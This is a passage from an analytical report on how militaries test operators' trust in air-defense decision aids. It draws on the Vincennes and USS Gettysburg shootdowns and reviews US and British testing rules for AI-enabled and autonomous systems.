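Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify an air track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favored the system's decisions, while the Navy's favored human decisions.

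A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning. If a contact did not reply, the crew was to send as many aircraft as possible to look at it. But if time was short, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

That instruction reduces the difference between the two services. Once time runs out, sailors will treat an aircraft that does not reply as hostile, whether they doubt the IFF or trust it completely. Doubting the equipment helps a friendly aircraft only if the crew has another way to identify it and time to use it.

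The comparison is useful but uncontrolled, because in its guidance the Army justified automatic operation by the very short time available against ballistic missiles, and Aegis crews often face slower targets. Official policy is also a limited guide to what a crew will do. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. Testers therefore can't infer how much a crew relies on the system from the mode the crew selects.

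### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian vessels in the Persian Gulf. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. At about 10:54 a.m., the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an aircraft its crew mistook for an Iranian fighter. The aircraft was an Airbus on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. According to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a paper on the conflicting interpretations of the event, the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles from the ship.

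The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, contradicted much of what the Pentagon had first told the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the two accounts. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the aircraft was outside its normal air corridor, diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty found that it was inside the corridor, at 10,000 feet and climbing, with a speed of 400 to 475 miles per hour.

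The crew was also wrong about the aircraft's IFF code. The airliner was transmitting on the civilian channel, not the military one, according to a summary by ADST, an association that collects American diplomats' oral histories. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) traced the military code to a different source, probably a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, where the operator's IFF query was still pointed.

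The hardest question is why sailors reported a descent when the system showed a climb. Investigators and later writers have offered four explanations, and each calls for a different kind of test.

Kahn and colleagues present the case as one in which a bias against automation caused harm. In the strict sense, this requires that someone saw the climbing altitude and refused to believe it, but they report only that the crew did not seem to recognize the information.

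Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, which reported leaked findings from the inquiry, attributed the error to sailors who misread the radar data under the stress of combat. Fogarty's report suggested more specifically that once sailors believed the aircraft was a fighter, they may have unconsciously distorted later information to fit an attack.

An operator who reads altitude as a number has to compare at least two readings to see whether an aircraft is climbing, which is much harder in a gun battle than in an office. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the devices that show critical information about approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

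*The Vincennes incident*, a paper based on the inquiry's unclassified data, examines whether the Aegis track numbers for Flight 655 and another aircraft were swapped. If they were, a sailor who typed in the number he remembered could have received an accurate altitude for the wrong plane. Changing how much he trusted Aegis would not have corrected that mistake.

Stress, expectation and a display that made the error easy seem to explain the evidence best. A track mix-up could have caused the first false reading. Distrust fits worst, although the outcome resembles it because the crew acted on a reading that differed from the system's.

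*Time* reported that sailors passed faulty information to Captain Will Rogers, who relied on them to read the system for him and then ordered the launch. A log that compared only the system's data with his order would record that he had overruled Aegis, even if he never saw what it was showing. When testing a team, testers therefore have to record what was on each person's screen and what that person told the next one.

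In his first statement, Crowe wrongly said the airliner was descending, and the error remained in official accounts until investigators checked it against other evidence. A test that relies on interviews afterward could pick up the same kind of error, since crews may sincerely remember readings that were never displayed.

Carlucci and Crowe said the mistakes did not amount to negligence, and no one was disciplined. Carlucci also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators, to make sure they were ready for combat. This assumes that some people are much more prone to such errors than others and that a test can find them. High scorers on the complacency scale described earlier turned out to be the better monitors, which is a reason to check the assumption first.

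### Testing a decision aid on ships' officers

The Navy also started a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in 1990. Some of its researchers worked on team training, while others built a prototype decision aid for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on the captain's behalf.

The aid addressed several weaknesses exposed by the *Vincennes* case. It displayed a track's recent history graphically, so that an officer could see whether an aircraft was climbing. It also showed the evidence for and against a track being a threat, so that an officer who had already decided it was a fighter would at least see the contrary evidence.

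Researchers tested the prototype with eight teams of experienced officers in simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast. The teams worked either with their usual displays alone or with the prototype added. With the prototype, they identified more of the critical contacts early, took more defensive actions against imminent threats and needed fewer exchanges to clarify what was happening.

These results are encouraging, though they come from a small number of teams, and experienced officers are much closer to the real users than online volunteers would be. All three measures show the benefit of an aid that presents the situation well, but not how often a team would notice if the aid attached the wrong aircraft's altitude to a track. More defensive action is also not clearly an improvement, because the crew of the *Vincennes* believed it was defending the ship when it shot down Flight 655.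 A trial has to count attacks on harmless aircraft as well as responses to real threats to measure how well teams tell them apart.

### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air and missile defense for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, in the Red Sea. On the night of December 21 (GMT), the strike group first struck Houthi positions. The Houthis answered sooner than the Americans had expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and the strike group's ships and aircraft spent several hours fending them off.

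Shortly before midnight, two F/A-18F Super Hornets were coming in to land on the carrier. Air Force Times reports that observers on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft were already back. The jets appeared as unknown tracks, and the cruiser's crew took them for cruise missiles and fired at both.

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis based mainly on the redacted investigation, gives the sequence. The *Gettysburg* detected the tracks at 11:23 p.m. and announced its first shot at 11:24. It fired at the second jet about 40 seconds later. By then the first jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its two crew members saw the missile turn toward them and ejected. The second jet's crew accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser also tracked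 a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command released the investigation on December 4, 2025 (*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). It described equipment that had been failing for weeks. The most detailed press account is TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, had become "noticeably degraded." The IFF failed intermittently. Sometimes the screen showed old replies or did not show replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted IFF code. At other times the replies did not match up with the ship's network for sharing radar data.

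The ship's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown, according to Shukla. In the last five hours, Mode 5 failed and was reset five times, and nobody reported this up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the sailors who then took over the watch in the combat information center, the room from which a crew fights the ship, did not know about the IFF malfunction.

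Other sources of information were weak that night too. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning plane overhead was having radar trouble.

### Over-reliance on equipment that the crew thought was working

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticized sailors for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Investigators also found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. This makes the case a better example of automation bias than the Tornado shootdown of 2003, when the Patriot crew had almost no other evidence to check the computer's label against.

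Even so, bias explains only part of the error. The investigation attributed it partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A sailor who believed that would have reason to treat a missing reply as a sign that the aircraft wasn't friendly. In Lee and See's terms, the crew's trust had low temporal specificity, meaning that it didn't change as the IFF's reliability changed from hour to hour. The crew could have adjusted only if someone had told them about the change or they had spotted it on the screen.

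A calculation shows how much it matters to know the state of the equipment. Suppose a ship is tracking 1,000 objects, of which 900 are friendly aircraft and 100 are missiles that never answer an IFF query. These numbers and the failure rates in the table are invented.

| Share of friendly replies that fail to reach the screen | Silent friendly aircraft | Silent missiles | Chance that a silent track is friendly |
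|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |

In a test with working equipment (the top row), a crew that treats every silent track as hostile would handle 991 of the 1,000 tracks correctly and stop every missile, which would probably please evaluators. With half the replies missing, the same rule would lead the crew to attack 450 friendly aircraft.

A more careful crew might radio the carrier about each silent track before firing. In a test on healthy equipment, this would look like a bad habit, because 100 of the crew's 109 calls would delay a shot at a real missile. In the bottom row, the calls would save 450 aircraft. So a test on healthy equipment may not predict how a crew will do on degraded equipment, and can rank two crews in the wrong order.

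To find out how crews cope with a degraded system, testers have to degrade it and vary what the crew knows. They can announce that the IFF is down to see whether sailors can work without it, or say nothing to see whether they notice. The *Gettysburg* case suggests also testing a handover, in which a watch that knows about the fault turns the ship over to the next. Injecting these errors is straightforward because testers only need to withhold or delay some IFF replies.

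Turning off one source at a time would still be too easy a test, because the investigation listed faults in three seemingly separate checks on an aircraft's identity: IFF, Link 16 and the shared radar network. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offered one explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, about nine months before the investigation report was released. He wrote that a single program on the ship was delaying IFF messages, Link 16 messages and reports from the electronic-warfare operators. One of those operators had identified the jet correctly, he said, but the report got stuck because the operator sent it by pressing a button instead of speaking.

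Eyer did not name his sources, so his account should be read with caution. It broadly matches what a Navy officer told reporters when the investigation came out. The officer said the Navy had found software problems in Aegis and that the one affecting IFF was not confined to cruisers. If Eyer is right about the details, the crew also lost a safeguard without knowing it. He explained that Aegis will not fire at a target that has given a valid Mode 5 reply, but that this lock works only if the reply gets through.

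### Forty seconds between two missiles

People outside the cruiser had better information. According to Air Force Times, the strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice a problem, seeing at 11:25 that a supposed enemy missile now had a friendly track on it. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the admiral, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

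The strike group worked by "command by negation," in which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgment unless a superior stops him. This is level 6 on Sheridan's scale, with a person in the machine's place. A superior who has not yet understood what is happening therefore approves the shot by staying silent. The investigation found that the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. To do so, he would have had to recognize that the first shot was a mistake in the roughly 40 seconds between the launches.

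The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the error. The watchstanders had been "trained on, and certified" in providing "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly enough to correct a colleague or superior, but they did not do it. That judgment may involve some hindsight, as Hawley thought the Army's verdict on the Patriot director did, because the information was scattered over several ships rather than in front of the person about to fire. But the carrier's approach controllers were already talking to the first jet, so one radio call could have identified it.

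The crew of the *Gettysburg* had little practice making that call. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. The crew took no part in planning the strike. Shukla reports that they had a few printed slides from the briefing, but the slides did not include the plan for the defending fighters or the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand over targets. A strike group official told investigators that joint training had meant moving down a list, with no chance to find out what didn't work and try it another way.

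This limits what any certificate for a single ship can show. The cruiser's crew could have been excellent at reading its own displays and still not have known which aircraft were due back, or whom to ask. Eyer goes further and claims the ship passed pre-deployment certification with a performance the Navy would have failed in the 2000s. He blames a shortage of cruisers. Asked about the deployment, a senior Navy official said fleet commanders certify units to deploy only if they are manned, trained and equipped for the mission. The public record does not show which of them is right about the *Gettysburg*.

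### The finding against the captain, and the repairs

The investigation put most of the blame on the *Gettysburg*'s commanding officer and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent." It found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The same finding cited the defective IFF and data links and the watchstanders' poor proficiency, and faulted the captain because he could have understood and mitigated both problems. He left the ship in January 2025, which The Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not said publicly whether it punished him.

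Holding the captain responsible for a known defect is reasonable if he knew how bad it was. Responsibility for the software is less clear. Officials told reporters that the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The IFF problem turned out to affect ships across the fleet, and more than 30 American warships had been in sustained combat in the region by the time the report came out. In principle, testing before deployment should have been able to find such a widespread fault. The episode resembles Patriot's misclassifications, but testers had found those before 2003, whereas the Navy says it discovered and fixed this fault through combat.

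The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, led by the center that develops tactics for its surface ships. How much they help the next crew will depend on how often they have sailors practice with broken equipment. The software repairs could make such practice more important, because sailors who rarely see the IFF fail will have less reason to suspect it when it does.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation as fleet commander, also criticized himself. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group from the state of its equipment and the proficiency of its crews. He thought an accurate assessment would have led to more questioning and better backup.

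## What US defense rules require testers to measure

When the Army tested Patriot, nobody had clearly defined "positive human control", and test procedures classed soldiers' performance under "supportability". US rules have since become more specific, at least for systems that use AI. Testers must now examine whether users can predict what such a system will do and recognize when it misbehaves. Official advice also covers how to measure whether users trust the system as much as its performance warrants.

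The military services must follow directives, instructions and manuals. Guidebooks and frameworks are only advisory, so a program manager can skip a test that a guidebook recommends without breaking a rule.

### Directive 3000.09 and the weapon itself

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. By this definition, a Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

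The directive aims to make failures that lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. Senior Pentagon officials must approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive's testing rules, reprinted in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), require realistic developmental and operational tests, including analysis of unanticipated behavior. Testers must confirm that any AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. After fielding, they must check that software changes have not degraded critical safety features.

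A tester could do all of this without learning how often crews follow a wrong identification. Directive 3000.09 requires controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand, but its testing rules do not require anyone to measure how well operators judge the system.

It is also unclear how far the directive applies to decision aids, because its definitions depend on what selects and engages the target, and a program that only ranks targets on a screen does not engage them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 by the online law and policy journal Just Security, recommends tightening the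 existing definitions instead.

The definitions may have changed since the January 2023 update, which was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security published its article, but the deadline passed on September 3.

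Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision requires the Pentagon to report how well operators recognize a weapon's errors.

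### Manual 5000.101: prediction, confidence and unexpected behavior

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) comes closest to a binding requirement to test trust. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It defines AI-enabled systems to include any software, application or tool that uses AI even in part, so it can cover a target-ranking aid even if the aid is not a weapon.

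The parent instruction, which the Department of Defense issued the same day, requires operational tests to use trained operators and equipment representative of what units will receive. Without trained operators, testers can't tell whether a mistake comes from the design or from poor preparation, which was the difficulty with the 2006 Patriot software test.

Manual 5000.101 requires test organizations to collect data on "human-machine integration". Three of the items bear directly on reliance:

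- how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope"
- "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", including the user's ability to interpret the system's decisions
- the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" and so prevent unintended results

The manual does not prescribe a method for measuring any of them. To test prediction, an evaluator could pause a scenario before the aid labels a track and ask the operator to write down which label will appear and whether it will be correct. Running the test in clear conditions and again under jamming would show whether the operator knows when the aid becomes unreliable. A Patriot crew that took this test before 2003 might have discovered that the system could classify a descending jet with a failed IFF transponder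 as an anti-radiation missile.

The item on confidence is the weakest. The manual's glossary does not define the word, and confidence alone is a poor goal. In 2003, Patriot crews had enough confidence in their system to fire based on its output. An evaluator who took the item literally could report success because a crew gave a bad aid high scores on a questionnaire. The item also mentions interpreting decisions, which makes it more useful because it directs attention to whether users have grounds for their confidence.

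The item on unexpected behavior comes closest to measuring discrimination but covers only half of it. When the two imaginary crews worked through 200 radar tracks, 20 of them wrongly labeled, crew A caught 4 of the wrong labels and crew B caught 16, so crew B would do far better on this item. But a crew that overruled every label would get a perfect score while rejecting 180 correct labels. The result means little unless testers also report how often the crew overruled the aid when it was right.

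A decision aid can also be wrong in a way its operators expect. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was watching for missiles, and the screen showed the plane as one. Such errors are probably the hardest to catch, and testers could miss them if they looked only at how operators handle surprising behavior.

Testers need wrong outputs to study any of this, and Manual 5000.101 provides some ways to produce them. It requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see, with new kinds of examples and room for "spurious or erroneous inputs". A robust model will often handle such inputs correctly, leaving no error for the crew to catch, whereas error injection shows the crew wrong outputs directly. The manual also requires testers to combine live equipment with simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely. They could use the same simulations to show crews false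 labels, though the manual does not explicitly require it.

The requirements for the model are much more exact than those for the user. Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of tracks labeled hostile that really are hostile) and recall (the share of hostile tracks that the model labels hostile). The manual describes repeating a model's training until it meets its performance requirements, but has no equivalent procedure for retraining crews until they catch enough errors. Even "workload", in the list on human-machine integration, means how much work the system can handle.

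This imbalance predates the manual and extends beyond it. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue that military testing has focused on the technology itself and neglected how it fits with its operators, which may affect performance.

### Reinforcement learning and generative AI fall outside the manual

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled with the right answer. It "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, a model learns to make a sequence of choices by trying them, often in simulation, and receiving rewards. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images.

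An aid trained on labeled pictures to recognize vehicles in drone video is therefore covered. An aid that learned to assign interceptors from thousands of simulated raids is not, and neither is a language model that drafts target lists from intelligence reports.

The excluded systems must still undergo operational testing under the Department of Defense's general instruction, which calls for trained operators and representative conditions. But they are not subject to the AI manual's more specific requirement to examine whether users can predict the system and recognize unexpected behavior. A careful test team could examine this anyway, but a team short of time might not, since no AI-specific rule would require it.

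The Pentagon's stated reason is that test procedures for these kinds of AI have not matured. This is reasonable, since requiring a procedure that nobody knows how to carry out would create paperwork without producing evidence. Reliance is also easier to measure when an aid uses supervised learning. A tester who knows what each vehicle is can mark every label right or wrong and check which labels the crew followed. When an aid recommends one step in a long air battle, a tester may have to see how the battle ends, and even then may not know whether another step would have worked better.

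The manual says it will be updated once procedures mature but gives no date, and no later version appears to have been published. It excludes generative AI but still tells planners to account for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source.

### Two guidebooks with different boundaries

Official guidance on developmental testing leaves a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later releases. For the AI it covers, it lists calibrated trust among the areas to test early, before design mistakes become costly to fix. It also warns that a machine-learning program can go wrong if it fails to account for automation bias.

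The AI guidebook excludes systems whose only AI is hand-written rules, because "nothing is new or special" about testing them. That is largely true of testing the code, but operators can still trust these systems too much, as Patriot's crews did with a rule-based classifier. A program that treats a rule-based aid as ordinary software could overlook the advice on calibrated trust, which its crews need as much as crews using other kinds of AI.

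The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers machines that act physically in the world, whether they run on learned models or complex rules, but excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". It covers a drone that picks its own route, but not a screen that ranks targets. The guidebook is, in its own words, "not a directive".

Its advice is still useful to anyone testing a decision aid. It distinguishes trust, which varies with a person's experience, training and personality, from the system's trustworthiness. Testers should find out where a system works, where it fails and where nobody can predict what it will do. They should also check whether operators, maintainers and commanders can understand the system from its displays.

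The guidebook also recommends testing what happens when a system needs a person to step in and nobody does. An ordinary test with two attentive soldiers at their screens would not include a case like the unattended Patriot battery near Najaf. Testers should also test the moments when control passes between machine and person, when an operator has the least time to catch up. But the guidebook describes the Pentagon's measures for teams of people and autonomous machines as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

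### The framework that defines calibrated trust

The most detailed advice on trust comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which wrote a framework in April 2024 for testing how people and AI systems work together. In May, CDAO (2024) announced this and three related frameworks, describing them as "aimed at building trust in AI-enabled systems". Testing trust differs from building it, because a good test should leave users trusting a poor aid less.

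The framework makes calibrated trust the goal. As the Department of Defense's AI guidebook summarizes it, users' trust is properly calibrated "when their reliance on the system matches the system's performance." Test plans should measure trust across operational conditions and compare it with the system's performance in each.

Comparing conditions is better than using a single average because it would show when a crew trusts an aid equally with and without jamming, even though jamming makes the aid much worse. But the definition can mislead if testers compare only rates. Crew A would then look better calibrated than crew B, although crew A is far worse at spotting wrong labels. To tell the crews apart, testers have to compare reliance with performance on each track.

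Trust and reliance form one of 13 concepts in the framework. Several of the others help explain why a crew follows a bad call:

| Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Mental models | Check how well users' picture of the system lets them predict its behavior |
| Boundary awareness | Check what users know about the system's limits |
| Situational awareness | Measure users' grasp of their surroundings by more than self-report |
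| Interpretability | Check whether information stays understandable when workload spikes |
| Explanations | Measure their effect on users' decisions and on the mission |
| Workload | Measure it in normal and, within safety limits, abnormal conditions |
| Emergence | Allow free play, so that behavior nobody scripted can appear |

CDAO recommends combining behavioral tests with interviews and surveys, including trust questionnaires. Each method captures something the others miss. Suppose an aid labels a friendly jet hostile and the operator accepts the label. The log of the run shows the mistake, and a survey may show that the operator trusted the aid highly. Only an interview is likely to reveal that the operator had doubts but thought the commander wanted a quick answer, a problem that better training about the aid's limits would not fix.

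Interviews can be inaccurate, as when crew on the *Vincennes* falsely reported that an airliner was descending, so testers have to check operators' memories against the log. CDAO found no ready-made measurements for explanations or for emergence, and it wanted new survey scales for several other concepts. It advises test planners not to commit to measuring situational awareness properly unless someone will fund the work.

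Under the framework, testers should judge the quality of training on "representative warfighters—not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews", meaning crews picked because they are unusually good. An engineer who built the aid knows which labels to doubt, and a contractor may have seen it fail hundreds of times, so their scores would be little evidence of how a newly trained sailor would perform on a night watch. Testers should also start testing early and test again after fielding, because people often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over their tasks.

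CDAO lists the framework among the resources on its website. But it is advice, so a program could meet its binding requirements while examining trust much less thoroughly than the framework recommends.

### No pass mark, and no published score

| Document | Force | Applies to an aid that only ranks targets? | What it contains on operators' trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding | Doubtful, unless the aid is part of a weapon | No measurement in its testing rules |
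| Manual 5000.101 | Binding | Yes, if it uses AI of a covered type | Prediction, confidence, unexpected behavior |
| CDAO framework | Advice | Yes, if it uses AI | Definition of calibration, methods, typical crews |
| AI guidebook | Advice | Yes, if it uses machine learning | Summary of the CDAO framework |
| Autonomy guidebook | Advice | No | Trust against trustworthiness, absent operators |

The directive's testing rules, the manual's list on human-machine integration and the actions that CDAO recommends set no pass mark for calibration. An evaluator can therefore measure how many wrong labels a crew catches but has no official basis for judging whether the result is good enough.

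The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook argues that policy should specify outcomes, decisions and processes rather than metrics, because new technology quickly makes metrics outdated. It also cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a test required crews to follow an aid exactly as often as it was correct, for example, a crew could pass by overruling the required number of labels at random.

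Proving that a crew meets a pass mark would also take many errors. Suppose the Navy required a crew to catch at least 90% of an aid's wrong labels. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need the crew to catch 29 out of 29 wrong labels, or 45 out of 46. An aid that is right 99% of the time would make only about 29 mistakes in 2,900 tracks, so testers would have to inject most of the errors. These counts assume the errors are independent, and testers would need more errors if many of them looked alike.

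Setting no numerical limit also has a drawback, because the judgment then falls to officials who may be under pressure to approve the system. The request to release Patriot's 2006 software left out the findings on human performance, and an agreed limit would have been harder to omit.

Each program could set its own limits instead of using one number for the whole Pentagon. An air-defense program might set a maximum share of friendly aircraft that crews attack and a minimum share of missiles that they engage. With both limits, a crew could not pass by accepting everything or rejecting everything. Manual 5000.101 already calls for program-specific targets for the AI model's performance.

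The public record also does not show how testers apply the manual's requirements. No published operational test report appears to score operators' trust in a named system. The closest result for the weapons discussed so far is probably the test director's finding that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. That finding is about skill and does not show how often crews followed the system when it was wrong. Classified or restricted reports may contain such figures, but outsiders cannot use them to compare aids or check whether crews improve.

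### Faster fielding with a smaller test office

The 2025 cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, did not repeal the binding documents of December 2024, but they affect who enforces them. Under Manual 5000.101, DOT&E reviews and approves exceptions for systems on its oversight list. GAO reported that the office shortened that list in 2025. The manual still applies to programs off the list, but the service that wants the system has more say over how strictly to apply it.

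Political leaders have meanwhile pushed for speed. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to address an acquisition system that lags behind technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

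A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving ..." (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memorandum on the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

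There is a serious case for speed. A base that waits two years for a better-tested defense faces drones without it in the meantime, and by then the enemy may fly something else. Dissatisfaction with the pace of testing has also spanned more than one administration. Congress ordered the review in which the Defense Science Board (2024) examined how to make testing more efficient and its oversight more effective. Nor does long testing guarantee that faults are found before combat. The Navy had worked on Aegis for decades before it discovered, through combat, the fault that hid friendly aircraft's IFF replies.

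But that fault was discovered when a jet was lost. Shortening a schedule also tends to hurt the measurement of reliance first, because it requires a nearly finished aid and trained crews, which are available only late in the schedule. Testers were underprepared even before the recent push. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed human-AI teaming and the development of a testing workforce among the Air Force's shortcomings in this field.

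The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook warns against deploying new capabilities before the Pentagon can test them, and against issuing guidance so slowly that the United States loses parity with its adversaries. Much of the disagreement about these two risks is over whether the services can learn about operators' mistakes as well after fielding as before it.

Testers could learn some things better from a real deployment, which has fatigue, boredom and an enemy that no test fully reproduces. But someone has to record what the aid showed, what the crew did and what the target actually was. In combat, the target's true identity may never become known, and a crew that wrongly attacks a vehicle may count the attack as a success. Even when the victim is known, as in the 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18, investigators may lack the recordings to reconstruct what happened.

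CDAO suggests limiting the risk by releasing an aid to a few users at first and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention. Manual 5000.101 similarly requires program managers to set criteria for further operational testing after fielding. Criteria based only on the model's accuracy will not show whether a crew has gradually stopped checking the model's labels. A program could watch for this by adding known errors to routine training and counting how many the crew catches each month.

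## British, European and international guidance

Outside the United States, guidance on military AI also aims for operators to trust a system about as much as it deserves. Three public documents from 2024 and 2025 cover the subject: a British directive, a European white paper and a list of test practices that American, Chinese and other experts agreed on. None requires measuring how often operators follow a system when it is wrong. The British directive comes closest, because it requires each project to set acceptance criteria for how people will use the system.

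### JSP 936 and the people who use the system

The British Ministry of Defence (MOD) sets out its rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, which separates mandatory requirements from recommended practice. It covers more kinds of AI than the US manual on operational testing, including reinforcement learning and generative AI, but gives testers few specific procedures. It also applies to software that recognizes objects in surveillance images or suggests courses of action to a commander.

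JSP 936 requires a project to involve users in developing and testing the system, and again when engineers update the software or retrain the model. The project must also write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria. An air-defense project could require ordinary crews to overrule at least 80% of the system's wrong labels while an enemy jams the radar. But JSP 936 does not require any criterion to concern operators' reliance on the system, so a project could also comply with a criterion about how quickly an operator finds a button.

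Projects must work out how much each group of people needs to understand about the system to deal with it responsibly. The MOD concedes that nobody may be able to explain how a machine-learned system reached a particular decision, and relies mainly on tests of overall performance instead. Those tests suit an official deciding whether to buy the system. But an operator has to judge one label at a time, and knowing that the aid is right 95% of the time does not help the operator tell which labels to doubt.

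If the AI advises an operator, the project team should also identify the operator's other sources of information, to show how much the AI influences the decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had almost no other sources. A project team that listed these sources before testing would know whether its operators had any way to catch a wrong label.

In JSP 936, the MOD calls training critical, partly because it helps users "calibrate their trust in the system" in different conditions. It wants the training to include rare cases that put the team under stress and force it back to older ways of working. But JSP 936 sets no test of whether users' trust is better calibrated afterward, leaving the measurement to each project.

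The requirements for the AI itself are firmer. Projects must set performance targets for it and demonstrate it across its performance envelope, including at the edges. Targets for the AI alone can favor the worse system, however. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, warned that a system whose AI is 95% reliable can do worse in practice than one whose AI is 90% reliable, if people struggle to correct the first one's mistakes. Invented figures for 1,000 friend-or-hostile labels show how:

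| | Aid that is 95% accurate | Aid that is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong labels that the crew catches | 10 (20%) | 80 (80%) |
| Right labels that the crew overrules (2%) | 19 | 18 |
| Final mistakes | 59 | 38 |

The crew makes 59 mistakes with the more accurate aid, nine more than if it had followed every label, but it corrects most of the less accurate aid's errors. A buyer who looked only at the AI's accuracy would choose the aid that the crew uses less well.

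### Who signs off, and on what assumption

Under JSP 936, a project's ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood and impact of harm, determines who must approve it. The riskiest projects go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Department-wide bodies oversee the next level down. The least risky projects are approved within the part of the ministry that runs them, such as the Army.

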